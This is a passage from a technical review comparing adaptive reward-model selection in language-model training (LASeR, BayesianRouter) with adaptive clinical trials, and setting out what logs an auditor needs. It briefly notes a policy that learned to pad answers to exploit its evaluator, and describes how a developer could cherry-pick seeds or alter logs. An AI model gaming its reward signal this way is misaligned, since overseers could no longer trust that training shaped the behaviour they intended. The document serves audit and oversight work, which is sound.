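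*A practical review of response-adaptive randomization* (*Statistical Methods in Medical Research*, 2026) covers trials from 2015 to 2024 and concludes that use of the method in practice remains limited, even though regulators have encouraged it. The review identifies mostly practical difficulties, including missing data, repeated measurements on the same patient and the variety of outcomes that trials record.

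### Which arguments apply to reward models

Developers selecting reward models have no equivalent of the duty to patients in a clinical trial. Prompts can't be harmed, and developers can discard a policy they dislike or return to an earlier copy.

Most of the practical objections to adaptive trials don't apply to reward model selection either. Trial teams have to explain changing odds to patients, hide them from doctors and, in Britain, often pay the company that runs the randomization for each change. Outcomes in the trials surveyed by Wilson and colleagues also took a median of 56 days, whereas a selector gets its reward as soon as the policy has trained on the batch. But that fast reward is only a surrogate. Three of the surveyed trials based their adaptations on an outcome that could be observed sooner than the main one, and one trial's report included a warning against relying on an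 unvalidated surrogate. LASeR and BayesianRouter use such a surrogate for every update.

Statistical power matters less than in medicine, at least to a developer who only wants a good policy. The labels chosen during the run directly shape that policy, while knowledge about the evaluators is useful only if the developer will use them again. Such a run resembles the rare cancer case because most of the benefit at stake is inside the experiment. A developer who wants to choose an evaluator for the next ten runs is closer to the heart-disease case, where power matters more.

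A pool of four to eight reward models also resembles the multi-arm trials where response-adaptive randomization (RAR) does best. But LASeR and BayesianRouter have no control arm with a protected allocation, and the selector's own choices help cause the drift, so the objection about time trends is stronger here than in medicine.

Adaptive selection of reward models can save computation, whereas adaptive trials aim to spare patients an inferior treatment. Nguyen and colleagues report that averaging the scores of four reward models took about twice as long as LASeR. Wu and Lu timed BayesianRouter with eight reward models and found it faster than always using the slowest, which has 32 billion parameters, but slower than always using the fastest. Selection therefore clearly takes less computation than an ensemble or a large reward model, but it has no such advantage over a small fixed reward model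 and is worth using instead of one only if it produces a better policy.

### What online adaptation has added

Two experiments compare a selector that keeps learning with one that stays fixed.

Nguyen and colleagues froze a LASeR selector trained on WildChat and reused it on the reasoning tasks. Its accuracy averaged 76.24%, against 76.32% for a selector that learned during the run. The frozen selector was behind by 0.18 points on StrategyQA and 0.17 on GSM8K, and ahead by 0.13 on MMLU. LASeR's results vary by similar amounts between random seeds, so learning during the run had no measurable benefit.

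The frozen selector had learned online in the earlier run, so this result suggests that a developer could explore in one run and reuse what was learned, not that exploration is useless. A frozen selector also ignores the rewards in the new run, so a lucky early batch can't affect its later choices. Its choices can still shift over the course of the run if the prompts change, for example when a curriculum moves from writing to mathematics.

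Wu and Lu's comparison favours adaptation. Adding online learning to the router trained beforehand raised BayesianRouter's win rate on AlpacaEval-2 from 61.61% to 63.23%. Scores also rose by 1.25 points on MT-Bench, 1.8 on Arena-Hard, 0.98 on GSM8K and 0.54 on MMLU.

These five gains are not all independent, because AlpacaEval-2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard all test the same trained policy. The five columns come from only three training runs per method. If online learning made no difference, it would still come out ahead in all three runs by chance about one time in eight. Each gain is also close to or below the standard error of a single score on its benchmark.

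Two further results in the same paper weaken the case for adaptive selection. Wu and Lu tried simply averaging the offline and online scores, and even the best of three weightings did worse than the offline router alone on all five benchmarks. The benefit therefore depends on using the offline estimate as a prior, and simply adding an online signal can make results worse. They also kept the router's encoder fixed and trained its final layer three times. With no online updates, this version averaged 88.35% correct on the unfamiliar pairs from RewardBench 2, compared with 88.23% for the complete method in the replay and 87.92% for the original offline router. Online learning thus added less to label accuracy (0.31 points) than the difference between the two versions of the offline router (0.43 points).

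### Fixed choices, ensembles and trained routers

The table shows how far each alternative scored below the adaptive method in the same paper. The LASeR column uses average accuracy on the three reasoning benchmarks, and the BayesianRouter column uses win rate on AlpacaEval-2.

| Alternative | Reward models run per answer | Points behind LASeR | Points behind BayesianRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 | 1.58 | 4.84 |
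| Best single reward model, in hindsight | 1 | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| Router trained beforehand | 1 | 1.72 | 1.62 |
| Selector frozen after an earlier run | 1 | 0.08 | not tested |
| Plain average or majority vote | 4 | 2.67 | 2.48 |
| Ensemble with weights learned online | 4 | 2.27 | not tested |
| Ensemble that favours agreed pairs | 4 | 0.91 | 1.49 |

A developer can't know in advance which reward model will work best, but a reasonable guess may come close. In LASeR's pool, the model ranked highest on the leaderboard scored only 0.26 points below the best one. In BayesianRouter's pool, the model that did best on AlpacaEval-2 also had the highest accuracy on human labels from one of the sources used to train the offline router. But it led by only about five pairs out of 1,723, and choosing the runner-up would have lowered the AlpacaEval-2 result by 1.5 points. A fixed choice avoids the statistical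 problems of adaptive selection, at the risk of picking a slightly worse model.

Ensembles do better when they take disagreement into account. Wu and Lu tested an ensemble that gives less weight to pairs on which the reward models disagree. It won 61.74% of comparisons on AlpacaEval-2, about the same as the offline router or the best single model, but it needed four times as many model calls. Nguyen and colleagues' ensemble with online weights scored 1.36 points below their agreement ensemble, so learning the weights during the run does not guarantee a better result.

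Routers trained beforehand have had mixed success. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on RewardBench data to pick a reward model for each prompt, and it did slightly worse than random choice. Of the reward models that judged a training example correctly, they labelled as best the one with the widest gap between its scores for the good and bad answers. This may have favoured models whose scores are simply more spread out. Wu and Lu's router learned from direct comparisons of which models were right, and it did much better than random choice. Preparing it took about 200,000 reward-model judgements, roughly two and a half times as many as the instruction-following run itself needed. That much preparation makes more sense for a developer who plans several runs.

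Neither paper tested the design that made Viele less enthusiastic about RAR. LASeR's pool contained two weaker models, OLMo and Eurus, which averaged 71.62 and 72.84 when used alone, and two stronger ones, Qwen and Zephyr, which both averaged about 75. A developer could try all four briefly, drop the weaker pair, and then choose between the other two at random with fixed probabilities. This would need one model call per answer, and keeping the probabilities fixed would prevent time-trend bias in comparisons between the remaining two. If this design matched LASeR, most of the selector's benefit would have come from avoiding bad reward models. Another useful baseline would use each reward model as often as the adaptive selector did, but in random order. Any remaining advantage for the selector would come from matching reward models to prompts or to stages of training.

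The experiments were also too small to show how much a selector gains by following the policy. Most of LASeR's policies had seven or eight billion parameters, and the one with 32 billion appeared in only two comparisons. BayesianRouter's policies all started from the same Llama 3 model. They were trained for a single pass on answers of at most 256 tokens, with updates only to small added matrices instead of all the weights. A policy trained this way may not change much, which would leave an online selector little to adapt to. Larger changes over a longer run would give the selector more to adapt to but also make its record less reliable, and no published experiment shows which effect grows faster.

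## What an auditor needs to check an adaptive reward signal

An adaptive reward signal is *auditable* if a third party can establish, for every update to the policy, which evaluator labelled the data, how likely the selector was to choose that evaluator, and what evidence the selector had then. An outsider may be unable to work out any of this from the final policy and its benchmark scores alone.

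A training run can be audited without being reproducible if a good log records the inputs to each decision. The auditor checks each decision against those inputs and doesn't have to recreate them. Replaying LASeR's selector over 4,200 batches would take about an hour and a half, at the 1.27 seconds per batch that Nguyen and colleagues measured. A run is reproducible if the same code, run again, gives the same policy. An auditor could then recover everything, but only by repeating the whole run, and exact repetition often fails. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of a loss. If two reward models have nearly equal LinUCB scores, that can reverse a choice, and from then on the two runs train on different labels. A judge hosted by an outside company may also have changed since the first run.

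A run can also pass an audit when its evaluator is wrong. In the earlier example of two selectors, one policy learned to pad nearly all its answers. A full log of that run would pass every check because the selector followed its rule in every batch, even though the evaluator it used most gave only wrong labels.

### How trialists make adaptive trials checkable

In December 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on adaptive trials, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree on common standards, endorsed a newer draft on 25 June 2025. FDA published that draft in September 2025 as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, marked "Not for implementation". E20 was probably still a draft in late 2026, because Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council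 for Harmonisation* reports that a different guideline became final in June, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports only the adoption of a stability testing guideline in November.

Under E20, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) specifies the adaptation rule, the number and timing of interim analyses, and the methods for the final analysis before the trial starts. The rule need not be binding. For example, a rule based on efficacy alone would be a poor guide if two doses proved equally effective but the higher one had an unexpected side effect. E20 therefore generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid when the sponsor departs from the plan. If a method is valid only when the trial follows its rule exactly, the sponsor must make that clear in the protocol.

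Randomization tests rerun the selector's rule, so they strictly require a record of every change to it. If an engineer drops a reward model at batch 900 because its labels look odd, that model's allocation probability is 0 from then on. Unless the developer logs the change, an analyst who reruns the published rule will simulate a different selector from the one used in training.

Sponsors also simulate the design to find its error rates. The drafters suggest 100,000 or more repetitions per scenario to estimate the type I error rate. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 repetitions will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%, and one from 100,000 between 4.9% and 5.1%. Sponsors include a well-understood design as a benchmark, record the random seed, and supply any custom code with instructions for running it. The scenarios have to cover the plausible range of conditions, which sponsors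 justify with earlier data.

A developer could do the same for a selector by simulating equally good evaluators under the reward trends seen in earlier training runs, with fixed random allocation as the benchmark. Endogenous drift makes this harder than simulating a trial. A success rate is enough to simulate a patient's outcome, but simulating a policy requires a model of how it responds to the labels it receives, and nobody has a reliable one.

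E20 calls time trends perhaps the greatest concern with response-adaptive randomization, and sponsors must explain how they will handle them. One option is to change the allocation at only one or a few interim analyses and fix in advance how much weight each stage gets in the final test. E20 also discourages deterministic allocation rules, partly because staff could predict the next patient's treatment. Predictability is less of a risk in training, where nobody steers prompts toward a particular reward model. But because LASeR's selector is deterministic, an auditor can't use analyses that depend on randomization.

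An *independent data monitoring committee* reviews the interim results and recommends adaptations. Its members come from outside the sponsor and have no other role in the trial. A separate group of statisticians prepares the committee's reports, and the sponsor should normally be able to carry out a recommendation without seeing the results behind it. If the sponsor gets access to unblinded results, it keeps a detailed record of who saw what.

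An adaptation can itself reveal results. Under the square-root version of Thompson sampling from the background section, someone who learns that the next patient has a 75% chance of getting the new treatment can calculate that the treatment currently has a 90% probability of being better. Doctors who knew this might enrol different patients. Sponsors can reveal less by using coarse rules, under which many results lead to the same change, or by withholding details of the change. *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* gives the example of telling hospitals that enrolment has not reached its target without revealing the new target.

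Developers can react to interim results even though prompts don't. An engineer who sees one evaluator falling behind may rewrite its instructions, extend the run or stop at a favourable checkpoint. A group outside the training team could take on part of the role of a trial's data monitoring committee by holding the audit labels and reporting only whether each evaluator was above a preset accuracy, such as 75%. The team could then drop a bad evaluator without learning which pairs it had failed on, and so could not tune the others to those pairs.

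CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, and its 2020 extension covers adaptive designs. Authors who follow it report the planned adaptations and the criteria for making them, how and how often the allocation rule changed the allocation probabilities, and how they kept interim results confidential. They also report which adaptations they made and give enough data to compare the participants in different stages. In training, the equivalent of that data would be the length, difficulty and accuracy of the policy's answers in each phase, which would show how much conditions changed while the selector was choosing reward models.

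### What to record during training

Neither guidance document covers machine learning, so applying these practices to reward-model selection is an inference from trials. The main difference is that reward-model selection can involve far more decisions. Villar and colleagues changed the allocation only between blocks of patients, so a trial with five blocks and three treatments has 15 allocation probabilities to record. BayesianRouter's main instruction-following run had about 80,000 pairs and four reward models, which makes about 320,000 probabilities.

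| Field | What to store | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy checkpoint | Saved weights at regular intervals, with batch numbers | Retrain a short stretch and compare the result with the next checkpoint |
| Prompts and answers | An identifier and the full text of each | Score the same answers again with any evaluator |
| Evaluator version | A fingerprint of the weights or the provider's version number, plus instructions and settings | Check that the named evaluator really gives the recorded labels |
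| Context vector | The numbers the selector received | Repeat the selector's predictions after the policy has changed |
| Allocation probabilities | One for every evaluator, including those not chosen | Check allocation floors and apply inverse weighting |
| Random seed | The seed and the random number behind each choice | Check that each choice follows from its probabilities |
| Selector reward | The value before and after rescaling | Separate a change in the loss from an effect of rescaling |
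| Selector state | The starting values and regular copies of the record | Find the point at which a replay departs from the log |

Most of this takes little space. For LASeR's 4,200 batches on GSM8K, the context vectors would take about 70 megabytes and the two million sampled answers about two gigabytes, at a kilobyte each. Saving the selector's state after every batch would take more than a terabyte, because each of the four reward models has a matrix $A_k$ with 4,096 rows and columns, and one copy of all four matrices takes about 270 megabytes. The developer can instead save one copy per pass over the data, and the auditor can rebuild the states in between from the logged contexts and rewards.

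Policy checkpoints take the most storage. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes, so ten copies take about 160 gigabytes. Restarting training exactly from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer's state. BayesianRouter's training changes only small matrices added to the model, so its checkpoints would be much smaller.

BayesianRouter's log should also include the mean and variance of the prior that came from the offline router, because an auditor can't replay even the first batch without them. Under the draft E20 guideline, sponsors who borrow outside data through a Bayesian prior explain where the data came from, how relevant they are and how much weight they will carry, and also analyse the trial without them. Regulators have not fully agreed on that part of the draft. Wu and Lu ran a similar check by testing BayesianRouter without its offline prior.

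A seed is weak evidence if the developer was free to choose it. Suppose a run starts with ten batches in which each of four evaluators has a 25% chance of selection. Any particular sequence of ten choices has about a one in a million chance, and a computer can try a million seeds in minutes. A developer who wanted one evaluator to label all ten batches could search for a seed that produced this, and every later check would pass. The auditor should therefore supply the seed after the developer has fixed the selection rule.

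Someone could also alter the log after the run. A standard protection is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that altering an entry breaks the match with all the later ones. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day, an auditor can detect changes to earlier entries.

### An audit worked through

Suppose a developer used Exp3 with two evaluators and $\gamma=0.2$. Both running scores start at 0, so each evaluator has a 50% chance of being selected for the first batch. The selector uses evaluator 1 if the random draw is below evaluator 1's probability, and evaluator 2 otherwise. The auditor starts from the same values and recalculates each probability from the logged choices and rewards.

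| Batch | Draw | Evaluator used | Selector reward | Probability of evaluator 1, logged | Probability of evaluator 1, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

After batch 1, evaluator 1's running score is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2, which gives it a 71% chance in batch 2. The log and the replay agree until batch 4, where the draw of 0.66 selects evaluator 2 under the logged probability of 0.64 but evaluator 1 under the replayed one. The auditor can work backwards to find that Exp3 would have calculated 0.64 if the reward in batch 3 had been 0.3 instead of 0.5. Either the selector received a different reward from the one in the log, or someone changed the log afterwards. The reward before rescaling would help the auditor tell which.

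If the developer didn't save the random draws, the auditor can still compare how often each evaluator was chosen with its logged probabilities. An evaluator logged at 5% in each of 1,000 batches should label about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it labelled only 25, the selector almost certainly didn't apply the 5% floor.

A successful replay shows that the log is consistent with the rule, but a developer could have invented consistent rewards and labels. The auditor next reruns the recorded evaluator versions on the stored answers from randomly chosen batches. If 5% of batches have false labels, checking 60 randomly chosen batches gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Only retraining directly tests whether the logged labels were the ones that shaped the policy. The auditor can restart training from a saved checkpoint, using only the logged pairs, and see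 whether the policy ends up close to the next checkpoint. At the 36 seconds per training step that Nguyen and colleagues measured, 100 batches take about an hour.

The auditor then checks the evaluators' accuracy. To estimate an accuracy near 85% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of audit labels needed is about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.85\times 0.15}{0.03^2}\approx 544$$

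An auditor needs about 544 labels to estimate accuracy over the whole run to within 3 points, and nine times as many, about 4,900, to estimate it to within 1 point. If the 544 labels are spread evenly over the run, each third has about 181, enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 5 points. In their model of mixed human and automated scoring, Ao and colleagues use an example price of 20 cents per human review. At that price 544 labels would cost about $109, though an expert checking long proofs would charge far more.

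The auditor, not the developer, should draw the pairs at random from the sealed log, and both evaluators should judge every pair. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Evaluator 2 right | Evaluator 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 right | 429 | 44 |
| Evaluator 1 wrong | 22 | 49 |

Evaluator 1 is right on 86.9% of the 544 pairs and evaluator 2 on 82.9%. The difference of 4 percentage points comes entirely from the 66 pairs that only one evaluator got right. Its 95% margin of error is about 2.9 points, so evaluator 1 is probably better. If each evaluator had judged a separate sample of 544 pairs, the margin would have been about 4.2 points, and the same difference could easily have been due to chance.

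The developer also shouldn't report the winning evaluator's score from the sample used to select it, because that score will usually be too high. Under E20, sponsors have to allow for the same bias in trials when they select the treatment with the best interim result. If four evaluators all have a true accuracy of 85% and each judges its own 544 pairs, the highest of the four scores will be about 1.6 percentage points too high on average. Scoring the winner on a fresh sample removes this bias.

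### What the audit would miss

A comparison between evaluators can't reveal a flaw that all of them share. Khosravi and Huo prove a similar result for companies that choose a language model for each type of work. If an error raises every model's measured quality on one type of work by the same amount, the best choice stays the same, but an error that favours a single model can change it. A flaw shared by all evaluators likewise leaves their ranking unchanged, but the policy still learns it because every available label contains it.

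Audit labels can expose some flaws that evaluators share, because they let an auditor compare each evaluator with human judgement as well as with the other evaluators. In the example, both evaluators were wrong on 49 pairs, or 9% of the sample, and an auditor could read those pairs for a common cause. This fails if the people who supply the labels share the flaw. If confident wording misleads both the evaluators and the people, the evaluators' errors will be counted as correct.

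Errors in the audit labels may also favour one evaluator, and more labels of the same kind won't remove this bias. Khosravi and Huo suggest lowering the current choice's score and raising its rivals' scores as far as the evidence plausibly allows, then checking whether the choice is still the best. Leaving sampling error aside, if biased labels could shift each evaluator's accuracy by up to 1.5 points, evaluator 1 would still lead in the worst case, by 85.4% to 84.4%, which settles the choice. If the shift could be 2.5 points, evaluator 2 might be better. With the amount of judge error that Khosravi and Huo measured on real data, the test settled only 1 of 210 decisions about which models to use.

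An auditor also can't tell from a single run what the policy would have become with other evaluators. Finding out requires repeated runs or short branches, which the saved checkpoints make possible.

### What developers disclose now

The published papers report much less than such a record would. Nguyen and colleagues give LASeR's choices only as percentages for the whole run, and Wu and Lu give no figures for how often LinUCB settled on one reward model. A batch-by-batch log of choices and raw losses could help show whether a shared trend in the rewards contributed to LinUCB settling on one model.

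Datasets in related fields also omit selection probabilities. Khosravi and Huo worked with six collections of data on language models and their workloads, but none recorded the probability of sending each request to each model, so they couldn't use inverse probability weighting. Recording these probabilities takes a few bytes per decision, but nobody can reconstruct them later without the selector's state.

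Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required most developers of new general-purpose models to document their training methods, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize. A developer could probably meet that requirement by naming the selector and its settings, without logging which evaluator labelled which batch.

An adaptive run contains thousands of decisions that a run with one reward model doesn't, and each can affect what the policy learns, so an auditor needs a full record of them. Developers may object that this makes adaptive selection harder to justify than a fixed reward model, and the objection has some force. Drug companies made a similar complaint about E20, telling the European Medicines Agency that justifying an adaptive design appeared to take more effort than justifying a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes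 to ICH E20 guideline*).

Under the E20 draft, the protocol for an exploratory trial may need only the general principles of its adaptations, because a separate trial will usually confirm the findings. Similarly, a developer who uses a selector only to produce a policy, and then tests that policy on trusted questions, could keep a few checkpoints and the parts of the log that take little storage. A developer who claims that one evaluator is better than another, or that the selector improved the reward signal, should keep the whole selection record, because it is evidence for the claim.
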